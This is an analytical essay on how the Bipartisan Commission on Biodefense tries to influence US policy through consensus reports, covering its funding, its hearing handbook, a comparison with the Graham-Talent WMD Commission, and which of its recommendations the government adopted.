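# How the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense tries to change US policy through consensus reports by former officials

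## What is the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, and how does it expect its reports to change policy?

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a privately funded group of former senior US officials from both main parties. It studies how well the United States could cope with biological threats and recommends changes in law and policy. Biodefense here means government work to prevent, detect, respond to and recover from biological attacks, laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks. The Commission has no legal powers. It holds public meetings, writes reports, and tries to persuade Congress and the White House to adopt its recommendations.

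Joe Lieberman, a former senator from Connecticut, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, led the group from its start in 2014, when it called itself the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. The other founding members were Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader; Donna Shalala, a former health secretary; Ken Wainstein, a former White House homeland security adviser; and Jim Greenwood, a former congressman who at the time ran the biotechnology industry's trade association. Nobody in government had asked for the study, and the members wrote in *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015) that they had given the charge "to ourselves". The panel lacked the legal mandate and public money of a commission that Congress creates by statute, and the end date that such a commission usually has.

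The 2015 Blueprint made 33 recommendations, each with action items, which are specific steps such as amending a named law. There were 87 action items in all. In April 2024, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published a new edition, *The National Blueprint for Biodefense*, as its fourteenth report, with 36 recommendations and 185 action items.

Lieberman died in March 2024, and Shalala now co-chairs with Ridge. *Promote the Antidote* (2026), the Commission's report on toxins, lists ten commissioners. Besides the chairs, they are Daschle, Greenwood, Wainstein, the former House members Fred Upton, Susan Brooks and Anna Eshoo, the former food and drug commissioner Margaret Hamburg, and Raj Panjabi, a physician who joined in February 2026. Asha George, a former Army intelligence officer and House homeland security staffer, directs a staff of four, including herself. For years the Hudson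 Institute, a Washington think tank, handled the Commission's money as its fiscal sponsor. In September 2025 the Commission moved to the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security at another think tank, the Atlantic Council (2025), which said the move would extend its reach to other countries.

### The steps from report to law

The Commission's reports and its main funder's grant pages together describe a theory of change, the steps by which an organisation expects its work to produce the result it wants.

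The commission relies first on its members' standing. On 28 October 2015, the day the panel released the Blueprint, Lieberman and Ridge testified before the Senate homeland security committee, which Lieberman had once chaired. Seven weeks later they met Vice President Joe Biden together with that committee's chairman and its senior Democrat, and in January 2016 National Security Council staff met the panel's staff to follow up. The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2019) gives these dates in a list of its own impact up to spring 2016. Few research groups could have arranged such meetings. This approach depends on serving officials continuing to listen to people who have left office, which becomes less likely with time because the colleagues who remember a retired senator retire too. Daschle, for example, left the Senate in 2005. New appointments help maintain these ties. Eshoo joined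 about eight months after leaving Congress, and when the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) announced her arrival, Shalala pointed out that several commissioners had served alongside her.

The members hold public meetings to learn what is wrong with biodefense. The 2015 Blueprint drew on four day-long meetings at which officials, academics and people from industry gave their views and took questions from the members. The Commission still holds such meetings. In December 2025 it spent more than five hours on supply chains and stockpiles, in a session available on video in the Atlantic Council's *Twisted sisters*. In April 2026 it met at the University of Michigan, according to the Gerald R. Ford School of Public Policy's *National biodefense leaders call for coordination and stable public health support* (2026). Staff then combine what they heard with interviews, published research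 and the commissioners' own experience. For the toxins report, they used no quantitative methods and reviewed no classified material.

This method relies on the invited experts to know where the gaps are and on experienced judgement to rank them. It seems a good way to find gaps but a weaker way to decide which matters most. The 2015 Blueprint sorted action items by how long each would take (up to one year, one to three years, or three to five years) rather than by how much harm each would prevent.

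Members from both parties then sign one set of recommendations. The Commission hopes this lets serving politicians of either party adopt them without seeming to give in to the other side. In both Blueprints, the members also soften their criticism by accepting a share of the blame for the country's poor defences, having run parts of the government themselves. But the Commission presumably has to drop any proposal that one commissioner will not sign. Open Philanthropy, the Commission's main funder, praised the 33 recommendations of 2015 as practical and largely uncontroversial.

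The staff turn the agreed positions into instructions. In many items in the 2024 Blueprint, the Commission recommends that Congress amend a named act to direct a named official to do a particular thing. For instance, it wants Congress to strengthen White House leadership by amending the National Security Act of 1947 to make the National Security Advisor the leader of national biodefense. The toxins report has a table that pairs each of its eight recommendations with a task for Congress and the officials who would carry it out. This format reflects what the panel's staff told Open Philanthropy in 2015, that some politicians would try to improve biosecurity policy if they had more capacity to design it and draft the bills. Finished wording is valuable to such politicians, but it does little when a proposal stalls for lack of money or because two committees both want control of it.

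A private body cannot introduce a bill, so it needs champions, meaning serving legislators or officials who take up a recommendation and push for it inside government. The panel found some early. In January 2016 Brooks and Eshoo, then both in the House, cited its work in a letter asking colleagues to support a bill on public health emergencies. Upton, then chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, cited it in an op-ed about the Zika virus. All three later became commissioners, which suggests the panel had built good relationships with them, but each had to leave Congress first, so the panel needed new champions there. Its staff had already told Open Philanthropy that turnover in Congress had left fewer members who treated biosecurity as a top priority and had staff for it.

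The Commission's last step is to keep asking in public what agencies and committees have done, on the theory that this gets them to act. In February 2023, George submitted a progress report on the 2015 recommendations with her testimony at a House hearing (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2023). The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Press Releases* show her preparing to testify to a House homeland security subcommittee again in September 2025. It is hard to tell how much this attention changes policy. The panel's early impact list includes hearings, op-eds, television interviews and 129,462,196 "media impressions" from the launch, but far fewer entries in which a law, a budget or an agency's plans changed.

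### A hearing in kit form

In May 2024, a month after the new Blueprint, the Commission issued a handbook for congressional committees, *Proposed Congressional Hearings on the Recommendations of the 2024 National Blueprint* (2024). It lists a topic, the committees with jurisdiction, and suggested witnesses and questions for each of the 36 recommendations. The 2015 Blueprint had a similar appendix, but without witness lists. The entry for Recommendation 10, on risks where artificial intelligence (AI) and the life sciences overlap, shows how complete the entries are.

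| Part of the entry | What the Commission supplies for Recommendation 10 |
|---|---|
| Topic | How agencies are bringing AI into biodefense, how AI could worsen the biological threat, and how to develop and deploy it responsibly in the life sciences |
| House committees | Science, Space, and Technology; Energy and Commerce; Armed Services |
| Senate committees | Commerce, Science, and Transportation; Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions; Armed Services |
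| Witnesses | The directors of the White House science office, the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department's advanced computing research office; the chair of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee; the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer |
| Questions | How to assess what text from large language models does for attack planning; what safeguards limit the use of AI to design biological weapons; what the government is doing to reduce the risk; how to find new risks early and which research to put first |

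The Commission intends this to be something a committee aide could turn into a hearing plan in an afternoon. The aide would also adopt the Commission's framing. In the first question, the Commission states as fact that language models have offered guidance that could help someone plan and carry out a biological attack, so a witness who disagrees has to begin by disputing the premise. The Commission suggests industry representatives as witnesses on other topics, but it lists no AI company for this one. For the hearing on Congress's own biodefense agenda, it suggests its two co-chairs.

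The entry also shows how much work remains for champions. Six committees share this one recommendation, and the Commission adds that the appropriations committees of both chambers have a role in everything in the handbook. In a question written for a different hearing, the Commission notes that 88 committees and subcommittees have some jurisdiction over homeland security and that most are unwilling to give any up. The handbook makes it easier for a chair who is already willing to act, but it doesn't give unwilling chairs a new reason to do so.

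### What the funder thought it was buying

Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants largely on behalf of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, heard about the panel in November 2014. By early February 2015 the panel had held two meetings and raised about $125,000, less than half of what it needed. It postponed its third meeting because it was unsure it would have enough money. Good Ventures gave $300,000. Open Philanthropy guessed that without this grant, the panel would have cancelled its last two meetings and tried to publish a limited version of the report.

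The main argument for funding the panel was that a small grant could influence much larger government spending. Private donors spent little on biosecurity policy, while the government had spent about $10 billion a year since the anthrax attacks of 2001, according to Lieberman and Ridge in Roll Call's *America Needs to Strengthen Biodefense Now* (2015). The first grant was 0.003 per cent of one year's government spending, so even a tiny improvement in how that money was used could be worth many times the grant. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends on the panel causing the improvement. Open Philanthropy wrote in advance that it did not expect to be able to establish this with much confidence.

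Open Philanthropy also had more modest reasons for its support. It was new to the field, did not trust its own staff to rank biosecurity policies, and wanted to see how a large group of experts would do it. The panel produced 33 recommendations and 87 action items, which was a lot for a funder seeking a ranking. By August 2016, when Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1.3 million, the panel was planning to concentrate on three to five of the 33 recommendations. The hope by then was to bring about new legislation or executive action, and to create champions for biodefense in Congress and possibly in the executive branch.

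The budgets show what this kind of influence costs. The first phase came to about $570,000. Of that, $196,000 went on honoraria for the members, at roughly $8,000 to $10,000 per person per event; $104,000 on public relations firms and publicity; and $102,500 on staff salaries. The panel thus planned to pay its eminent members nearly twice as much as the people who drafted the report. That follows from the theory, in which the names do much of the work. The second phase looked more like an ordinary advocacy group:

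| Item in the 2016 budget | Share |
|---|---|
| Staff salaries | 49% |
| Honoraria for members | 17% |
| Public relations and communications | 16% |
| Policy support | 9% |
| Travel | 4% |
| Administration | 3% |
| Catering | 2% |

Open Philanthropy saw several risks in the grant. Policy change is difficult, and a similar effort, the 2011 report card from a private centre on weapons of mass destruction, seemed to have changed little. The panel's staff knew policy but might lack expertise in publicity. The panel's priorities might also differ from Open Philanthropy's. The panel wanted to protect the United States, while Open Philanthropy cared most about pandemics that could become global catastrophes, and less about agents such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person. Robert Kadlec, the founding staff director whose reputation had helped attract the grant, also left for a senior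 job with the Senate intelligence committee soon after the grant decision.

Open Philanthropy set three kinds of test for the 2016 grant. The first was the quality of the reports and events. The second was intermediate results: meetings with the new administration, more champions, hearings that featured members or cited their work, and press coverage. The third was policy, meaning whether Congress or the executive branch had adopted any of the priority recommendations, whether oversight had improved, and whether the biodefense budget had grown. The intermediate tests are too easy, because former cabinet secretaries and Senate leaders can usually get meetings and invitations to testify whatever happens to their recommendations. Open Philanthropy also judged the first phase's policy impact from materials provided by the panel's own staff.

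Open Philanthropy's published explanations of its grants became shorter after 2016. Its *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense* (2017) describes a top-up in two sentences. For the 2018 grant, Open Philanthropy referred readers to the 2015 and 2016 pages, and its *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense* (2020) adds a short description of the work. It wrote only two sentences in December 2021, and did the same for its largest single grant, announced in July 2022, and for the two grants it recommended in 2025. Open Philanthropy did not report on any of these pages how the Commission had done on the 2016 tests.

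| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | $300,000 | The first report and its publicity |
| August 2016 | $1,300,000 | Continued work to the end of 2017 |
| February 2017 | $500,000 | Top-up to the 2016 grant |
| January 2018 | $2,588,162 | General support for two years |
| February 2020 | $2,970,000 | General support (two grants) |
| December 2021 | $1,350,000 | Work on US biodefense policy |
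| July 2022 | $5,200,000 | The same, for two years |
| 2025 | $4,600,000 | The same, for two years (two grants) |
| **Total** | **$18,808,162** | |

The funder gave all of this money before it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. The total over a decade is less than 0.2 per cent of one year's federal biodefense spending, based on Lieberman and Ridge's annual figure.

### Money from the industry

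All of the panel's funding came from the biodefense industry until Good Ventures began supporting it, and companies continued to give afterward. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's undated *Sponsors / Donors* page lists two current donors, Open Philanthropy and the vaccine maker Bavarian Nordic. Past donors include Emergent, SIGA, PharmAthene and Elusys, all of which have developed vaccines or drugs against anthrax or smallpox, and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the trade association that Greenwood led while he sat on the panel.

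The US government is the main buyer of such products, and the Commission keeps urging it to buy and develop more of them. In 2015 the panel wanted the government to "fully fund and incentivize" medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for biological threats. In 2024 the Commission called US investment in developing them "dangerously insufficient". The panel's early impact list includes a doubling of the BioShield Special Reserve Fund, which pays for countermeasures for the national stockpile, and a substantial increase for BARDA, the federal agency that funds their late-stage development. A sceptic could see this as suppliers paying respected former officials to ask the government to buy more of their products.

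Kadlec's career adds to the suspicion. According to Roll Call's *Trump health official's approach to contracts faces scrutiny* (2020), he co-founded another biodefense company with Emergent's chief executive in 2012. He sold his share to that executive in 2015, the year he left the panel, and later ran the federal health department's preparedness office, which awards countermeasure contracts. House Democratic staff named him as a former Emergent consultant in the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). Their inquiry was about Emergent's government contracts and manufacturing failures, not the Blueprint, and nothing in it shows that the company shaped the panel's text.

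The Commission's public answer amounts to disclosing its funding. It lists its donors, and both the 2015 Blueprint and the 2026 toxins report state that industry helps to pay for the work. Readers can then discount the advice, but they have to judge by how much. The sums suggest a modest discount, because the $125,000 raised by February 2015 was about a fifth of the first phase's budget and the Good Ventures grant covered more than half. Some of the advice also goes against a vaccine company's interests. In 2015 the panel complained that investment had gone almost entirely to drugs and vaccines at the expense of diagnostics (though Luminex, a diagnostics company, is also a past donor). In the toxins report, the Commission asks the government to favour broad-spectrum treatments over single-agent vaccines for the stockpile.

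Company funding could be a problem even if no one changed a sentence for money. Companies can support people who already believe that the country needs more countermeasures, so that those people are heard more. Philanthropy can do this too. Open Philanthropy has its own view of which biological risks matter most, and in the 2024 Blueprint the Commission thanks Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had investigated the 2020 grant for the funder, for his assistance and support. But Open Philanthropy does not sell vaccines. The objection is strongest against the calls for countermeasure spending, where a reader would want evidence from someone the suppliers do not pay. It is much weaker against proposals for a national strategy or clearer leadership in the White House.

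## How does the Commission differ from the Graham-Talent WMD Commission and other commissions?

The 2011 report card that made Open Philanthropy doubtful came out of an effort that Congress started in August 2007, when it passed Public Law 110–53 (2007) to carry out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. The law set up a new commission on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator, chaired the nine-member WMD Commission, and Jim Talent, a former Republican senator, was his deputy. Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins, a Republican colleague, wrote the legislation that created it, as Collins noted in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2009).

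Congress gave the Graham-Talent commission 180 days to do its work. The commission had more than two dozen staff, drawn from the national security, intelligence and law enforcement communities, and interviewed more than 250 officials and outside experts. It held eight main meetings but only one public hearing, whereas the Blue Ribbon panel later gathered much of its information in public. The members also travelled abroad, and in September 2008 they were in Kuwait waiting for a flight to Islamabad when a bomb wrecked the hotel where they were due to stay.

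The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism published its findings in *World at Risk* in December 2008. Its mandate also covered chemical and radiological weapons, but it chose to deal only with nuclear and biological ones, which could kill the most people. It made 13 recommendations, on subjects from laboratory security to Pakistan. It thought the government had put too little effort into prevention on biological weapons. It also wanted one senior White House adviser in charge of WMD policy, much as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense would later want one leader for biodefense.

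The members of the Graham-Talent Commission wrote that unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and that a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. This forecast drew more attention and more criticism than the recommendations did, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*.

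### What became of the forecast

No terrorist attack caused mass casualties with a nuclear or biological weapon by the end of 2013. The forecast was conditional on the world failing to act, so the WMD Commission could in principle say that the world had acted in time. That defence is hard to make for biological weapons, because Graham and Talent complained in January 2010 that the government was showing no urgency about them.

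A single miss is some evidence against a forecast but does not refute it, since an event with a 60 per cent chance fails to happen four times in ten. The WMD Commission gave less than a 50 per cent chance that the event it forecast would not happen, while a sceptic who put the event's chance at 5 per cent would have given 95. The outcome therefore favours the sceptic by about two to one.

The reasoning behind the number was thin. When the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) restated it, Graham and Talent gave four grounds: terrorists were trying to get such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, al Qaeda had global reach, and the materials and technology were spreading. These are reasons to think the risk was rising, but they don't establish a probability of 50 per cent. Graham and Talent added that Mike McConnell, then director of national intelligence,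 had endorsed the assessment. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *WMD Prevention and Preparedness Act of 2009* (2010), a report on a bill, instead says that McConnell gave the warning and the WMD Commission seconded the part about biological weapons. McConnell spoke on 2 December 2008, the date on the WMD Commission's report, so the two judgements were probably not independent.

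The Arms Control Wonk blog post *WMD Terrorism Commission Report* (2008) compared the commission's report unfavourably with a 22-page report on nuclear proliferation from 1965, which the blogger said had "made an argument". Sceptics of bioterrorism objected more substantively that terrorist groups had found sophisticated biological weapons too difficult to develop and use, and that officials were overstating the threat.

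Graham and Talent answered them in the WMD Center's *Bio-Response Report Card* (2011). They argued that the past is a poor guide when technology is changing. They gave the example of the US Navy, which concluded in June 1941 that Pearl Harbor was too shallow for torpedoes dropped from the air, a problem Japan solved by September. They also cited a 1999 Pentagon study in which people with no background in biological weapons and no access to secret files made a good-quality powder of a bacterium related to anthrax.

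That experiment is better evidence than the analogy, but it tested only production and used a substitute for the real agent. The cases that the Senate committee collected offer some support to both sides. Al Qaeda had set up a laboratory in Kandahar and worked on anthrax. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from its headquarters in 1993, but used a strain that could not cause disease. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the Justice Department concluded that a researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute had sent them. On this record, the sceptics were right that amateurs had struggled, and the attacker who succeeded was a professional. This was a good reason to tighten laboratory security, but weak support for predicting an attack by a particular date.

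### A failing grade and four dead bills

In 2009 Congress gave the WMD Commission another year to help turn its proposals into action. Graham and Talent spent part of it on a report card with 17 grades, which they decided themselves after consulting the other members. They gave an F for the ability to respond quickly to a biological attack and limit casualties. They said the country had no national plan for coordinating such a response. Developing the necessary vaccines and drugs would cost an estimated $3.4 billion a year for five years, and Congress had provided less than a tenth of that for 2010. The country had months of warning about the H1N1 influenza epidemic of 2009, but the epidemic peaked before most Americans could get a vaccine.

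The chairs gave the administration an A for its strategy on bioforensics (tracing where a pathogen came from) and praised it for quickly reviewing the security of dangerous pathogens. They gave Congress an F for failing to consolidate its oversight of homeland security, which they said was spread over between 82 and 108 committees and subcommittees. In 2024 the Commission was still making the same complaint, citing 88 committees and subcommittees.

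The executive branch produced strategies and reviews fairly quickly, but new law did not come as quickly. In September 2009 Lieberman, who chaired the Senate homeland security committee, and Collins introduced the *WMD Prevention and Preparedness Act of 2009*. It would have set stricter security rules for the most dangerous pathogens, required a national strategy for handing out medicines in an emergency, and expanded trials in which postal workers delivered them. Graham and Talent (2009) gave the committee their support in their *Statement from Chairman Bob Graham and Vice Chairman Jim Talent*. The committee approved the bill by eight votes to one, and Lieberman cited the 2013 forecast in the announcement, *Committee Approves Weapons of Mass Destruction Bill*.

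The Senate bill then stalled while the committee took 13 months to file its written report, which included minority views and reached the Senate calendar on 17 December 2010, with only weeks of that Congress left. A House version, the *WMD Prevention and Preparedness Act of 2010*, was placed on the House calendar five days later. An earlier House bill had been sent to the Subcommittee on Horticulture and Organic Agriculture. All three bills lapsed when the session ended.

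House members tried again in June 2011 with a bill later titled the *WMD Prevention and Preparedness Act of 2012*, which would have given the president a special assistant for biodefense. Talent and Robert Kadlec, who later became the Blue Ribbon panel's first staff director, testified for it, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Joint Subcommittee Hearing*. The committee passed the bill by unanimous consent, and its chairman, Peter King, said in *Homeland Security Committee Passes Legislation on WMD Prevention and Preparedness* that it carried out many of the WMD Commission's recommendations. The bill reached the calendar on 30 November 2012, again just before a Congress ended, and did not advance further.

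This history raises doubts about the Commission's theory of change. The WMD Commission had eminent members from both parties, finished bill text, and champions who chaired relevant committees. Its Senate champion, Lieberman, chaired the homeland security committee and had helped create the WMD Commission. But the bills also covered health, agriculture and intelligence, and a homeland security chairman could not guarantee the support of other committees or time on the floor.

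### The WMD Center's grades

When the WMD Commission's public mandate ran out in early 2010, Graham and Talent founded a non-profit, the Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center, and brought along Randy Larsen, the commission's former executive director. The Skoll Global Threats Fund and the Smith Richardson Foundation paid for the center's main product, the October 2011 report card.

This time they graded the country's ability to respond to biological events, regardless of what policies the government had adopted. Eleven outside experts advised on the method and other specialists helped with the research, but the four people who ran the WMD Center took sole responsibility for the grades. They considered seven parts of a response, from detection to environmental cleanup, and judged most of them against six kinds of event, from a small release of a non-contagious agent to a global epidemic.

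| Kind of event | Detection and diagnosis | Attribution | Communication | Supply of countermeasures | Handing out countermeasures | Medical care | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, non-contagious | C | D (anthrax only) | B | B | B | B | B |
| Small, contagious | C | F | B | B | B | C | – |
| Large, non-contagious | D | F | C | D | D | D | F |
| Large, contagious | D | F | C | D (smallpox B) | D | D | – |
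| Large, drug-resistant | F | F | C | F | F | F | F |
| Global, contagious | F | F | C | F | F | F | – |

The process for developing and approving countermeasures got one grade, a D. Of the 40 grades in total, 15 were Fs and none were As.

The Bio-Response Report Card advised the government to concentrate on large attacks with known agents and raise its D grades to Cs, rather than start with the most extreme events. It argued that preparing for a global outbreak of a deadly virus with no countermeasure could use up most of the biodefense budget with no measurable return. This was a real attempt to rank priorities, which the 2015 Blueprint lacked, but the ranking was close to the opposite of Open Philanthropy's own.

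### Would a friendlier report do better?

Open Philanthropy cited only the 2011 report card as a precedent for its doubts in 2015, and admitted knowing little about the record of similar projects. Former panel staff told it to expect more policy change this time because the panel was being more cooperative and framing its report as policy advice, and because it was proposing better policies, whereas the WMD Center had concentrated on flaws in existing ones.

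The second reason is weak. The report card was mostly a list of failings, but it ended with a chapter of priorities covering leadership, nationwide planning, and steady investment in science. Graham and Talent had also already made 13 recommendations in 2008, several of which became bill text. Those bills failed, so the two senators were not held back by a shortage of proposals.

Tone is harder to judge. A table full of Fs is not diplomatic, although the report card also called the officials its writers met "incredibly hard working and dedicated". The panel's 2015 report did sound more collegial, partly because the members accepted some of the blame. But in 2021 the Commission published an assessment of the government's progress on each of the 2015 action items. This was closer to what the WMD Commission did in 2010 than to the 2011 report card, because the Commission was assessing progress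 on its own recommendations. Any group that keeps pressing the same recommendations will probably do this eventually, because at some point it has to say in public which ones the government has ignored.

The larger differences between the bodies lie elsewhere.

| | WMD Commission | WMD Center | The Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Act of Congress, 2007 | None | None |
| Money | Public | Foundations | Mostly Open Philanthropy, some from industry |
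| Lifespan | 180 days to report, then one extra year | No fixed end; founded 2010 | No fixed end; founded 2014 |
| Information | Over 250 interviews, staff from security agencies, one public hearing | Outside advisers, briefings from officials | Public meetings, interviews, published research |
| Scope | Nuclear and biological weapons | Response to biological events | All of biodefense |
| Tone | Alarm, with a dated forecast | Letter grades, with praise for officials | Advice, with some shared blame |
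| Follow-up | Report card, testimony | Testimony | Progress reports, hearing handbook, new Blueprint |

Congress had asked for the Graham-Talent Commission's advice through a legal mandate, and its leaders were waiting to receive it. The mandate also set a deadline, and after two reports the members had to find private money to continue. Nobody asked the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense for its advice, but it has been able to keep giving it for more than a decade.

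### What makes commissions succeed

The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the bipartisan character of congressional commissions may make their findings easier for politicians to accept. Critics say that commissions can be expensive, that decision-makers mostly ignore them, and that Congress uses them to avoid hard decisions.

Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, has done the most to test this. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), he analysed all 51 official commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006, and he later extended the data to January 2009 in *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013). He checked whether the government fully or partly adopted the recommendations each commission had stressed most within two years. He also asked participants and responsible officials to rate each commission's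 effect on policy from one to five. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of his 2011 book with his reply, reports 209 interviews and a median rating of 2.95.

Timing mattered most to a commission's success. *What Makes Commissions Successful* (Tama and Kirchhoff 2019), a memo to a new commission on AI, separated commissions set up after a disaster from "agenda" commissions, which officials set up to develop new policy when there has been no disaster. The government fully adopted 56 per cent of the post-disaster commissions' key recommendations and partly adopted another 15 per cent. For agenda commissions, the figures were 31 and 17 per cent. Tama also expected commissions to do better if the executive branch created them, because they start faster, and if they had a narrow mandate. The reviewers thought his data largely supported this, except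 for the 9/11 Commission, which got the highest rating, 4.61, although Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate.

Unanimity seems to help, but it is common. Tama (2011) wrote in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* that more than two-thirds of the panels issued unanimous reports, and that agreement is not enough when political conditions are wrong. About half of agenda commissions' main proposals still lead to nothing. This should temper hopes for the Commission's consensus method, since agreement looks more like a basic requirement than an advantage over other commissions.

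These measures have problems. One reviewer, Loch Johnson, pointed out that some ratings rested on as few as two interviews. A commission on terrorism scored 3.08 although the government adopted none of its main proposals in the next year and a half. A commission on intelligence, which Johnson had worked for and thought more influential, scored 2.78. Tama also counts reforms that were adopted but not carried out properly. Amy Zegart, who used the stricter test of implementation, found that intelligence commissions achieved little in the 1990s. Disasters make governments act with or without a commission, so they may explain some of the gap between 56 and 31 per cent.

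Still, the WMD Commission's failure in Congress is roughly what Tama would have predicted, because Congress had created it, its mandate was very broad, and no recent attack had pressed lawmakers to act. The influenza pandemic began a few months after *World at Risk* was published, but the bill still did not come to a vote.

The Commission falls outside Tama's data because he counted only temporary panels created by Congress or the executive branch. Its chances could be worse than an agenda commission's, since no official asked for its work. But it has no end date, so it can keep its proposals current and its staff available until a crisis comes, an advantage that Holsti and colleagues help to explain. In January 2001, a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman proposed a homeland security agency, and almost nobody paid attention. After the attacks that September, Lieberman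 took up the idea, and by November 2002 the Department of Homeland Security existed. Lieberman had therefore seen firsthand how a neglected proposal can become law after a crisis.

The Commission's long list of recommendations is a weakness by comparison. Its 2024 Blueprint has 185 action items, while Hart and Rudman had one big idea that people could remember. Tama found no clear evidence that shorter lists do better, but he did find that journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful of a commission's recommendations, and he advised commissions to push hard for a few.

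### Commissions with serving legislators

Congress can also put its own members on a commission, but Tama was wary of this. Of the 18 people on the 2010 federal deficit commission, 12 were serving members of Congress under the usual party pressures, and only 11 of the 18 backed the final plan. He thought respected former members would have served better, and the Commission uses that model.

More recent evidence is more favorable to the idea. Two serving legislators chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. According to the think tank FDD (2025), Congress and the executive branch had wholly or partly carried out 58 per cent of the commission's 82 recommendations within two years of its March 2020 report. That is higher than the 48 per cent for Tama's agenda commissions, and it covers every recommendation, whereas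 Tama counted only the prominent ones. FDD drew on interviews with the commission's own members and staff, so its figure is probably somewhat generous. FDD also attributes some of the commission's success to its subject, since the parties had not yet taken fixed positions on cybersecurity.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology works in a similar way, and its field overlaps with the Commission's. It is a statutory body chaired by Senator Todd Young, and its members include serving senators and representatives. Its main report, published in April 2025, emphasizes competition with China more than defence against disease. Its members in Congress can introduce their own recommendations as bills, whereas the Commission has to persuade someone else to do it. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 includes one measure these members wanted, restrictions on federal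 dealings with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, though other legislators had been promoting that idea before the report. Tama's two-year window for this commission runs until April 2027.

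## Which recommendations were adopted, and how much credit can the Commission claim?

In 2015, the Commission's members said that Congress and the executive branch could carry out all 87 action items in the Blueprint within five years. The Commission has published one full count of the government's progress since then. Its *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021), released that March with information up to January, reported that the government had completed three of the items.

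| Label | Items | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 3 | The government did what the item asked | Congress gave BARDA back control of its own contracts |
| Partial action | 56 | The government took some step | The White House issued a national strategy without a full plan for carrying it out |
| Inaction | 22 | The government did nothing | The disease control agency considered placing medical kits with emergency workers and their families, and declined |
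| Crisis action | 6 | The government took an emergency COVID-19 measure that might not last | President Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the COVID-19 response |

The Commission gave no rule for telling partial action from inaction, and some of its labels look too generous and others too strict. It asked the White House to include the Federal Emergency Management Agency in planning for cleanup after biological attacks. It saw no sign that this had happened, but still scored the recommendation as partial. The Commission also asked Congress to fund a grant program for state and local health departments at the authorized level or the president's request, whichever was higher. Congress provided $695 million for fiscal year 2021, which was more than either amount, but the Commission scored that recommendation as partial too.

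One of the three items counted as completed is debatable. The Commission wanted Congress to fund a network of animal health laboratories at its authorized level. The 2018 Farm Bill raised that level to $30 million, but the network received about $16.8 million in fiscal year 2019. It could also draw on a separate $40 million a year for agricultural security. I would therefore treat the count as a rough guide.

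The reported numbers also varied around the time of publication. HSToday, a homeland security news site, quoted Lieberman that week as saying that the government had partly addressed 54 items and taken no action on 24. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *On Pandemic Anniversary, Commission Finds U.S. Remains at Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2021) gives the same quotation with 56 and 22, which match the report.

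There seems to be no later total. Two weeks after the report, the Commission launched a web page to track progress, which it announced in *New Interactive Tracker to Provide Real-Time Updates on Federal Biodefense Actions* (2021). But George gave a Senate committee the old figures in *Statement for the Record* (2022), and in another *Statement for the Record* (2023) told a House subcommittee only that Congress and successive administrations had addressed "many" of the recommendations. In 2024 the Commission replaced its list of recommendations with a longer one, which makes the old count hard to extend.

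### The National Biodefense Strategy

The National Biodefense Strategy is the Commission's best case for its influence. In 2015 the panel asked the White House to replace many separate policies with one strategy for the whole government. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017, which President Obama signed in December 2016, required the departments of defense, health, homeland security and agriculture to write one. The Trump administration released the strategy in September 2018, along with a presidential memorandum on how to carry it out.

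The act also resembled the Blueprint in its details. The panel had asked for a review of existing biodefense policies, and it wanted Congress to have its auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compare the government's resources with what the strategy would require. Congress put both requirements into the act but left out the panel's idea that the Vice President should direct the work.

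Implementation of the strategy went badly. The Trump administration had the health secretary chair a steering committee of departments, but he could not give the other departments orders. The committee's first assessment of federal biodefense programs was due in June 2019 but did not reach the White House until December 2020. Officials had planned to release a proposal in late 2019 for holding agencies to account, but never did. The plan published with the strategy had goals but no deadlines, and it did not assign tasks to specific agencies. In February 2020, after COVID-19 had reached the United States, a GAO review called the structure promising but found that nobody had central authority over the agencies' policies and budgets.

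Congress ordered a better plan in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. The Biden administration's update of October 2022 described agencies' roles in more detail and moved leadership into the White House. The Commission had also wanted Congress to require a new review every four years, so that updates would not depend on each president's interest, and it was still asking for this in 2024. *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, published in September 2026 by the Commission's new host, the Atlantic Council, called on the second Trump administration to revise the 2022 version.

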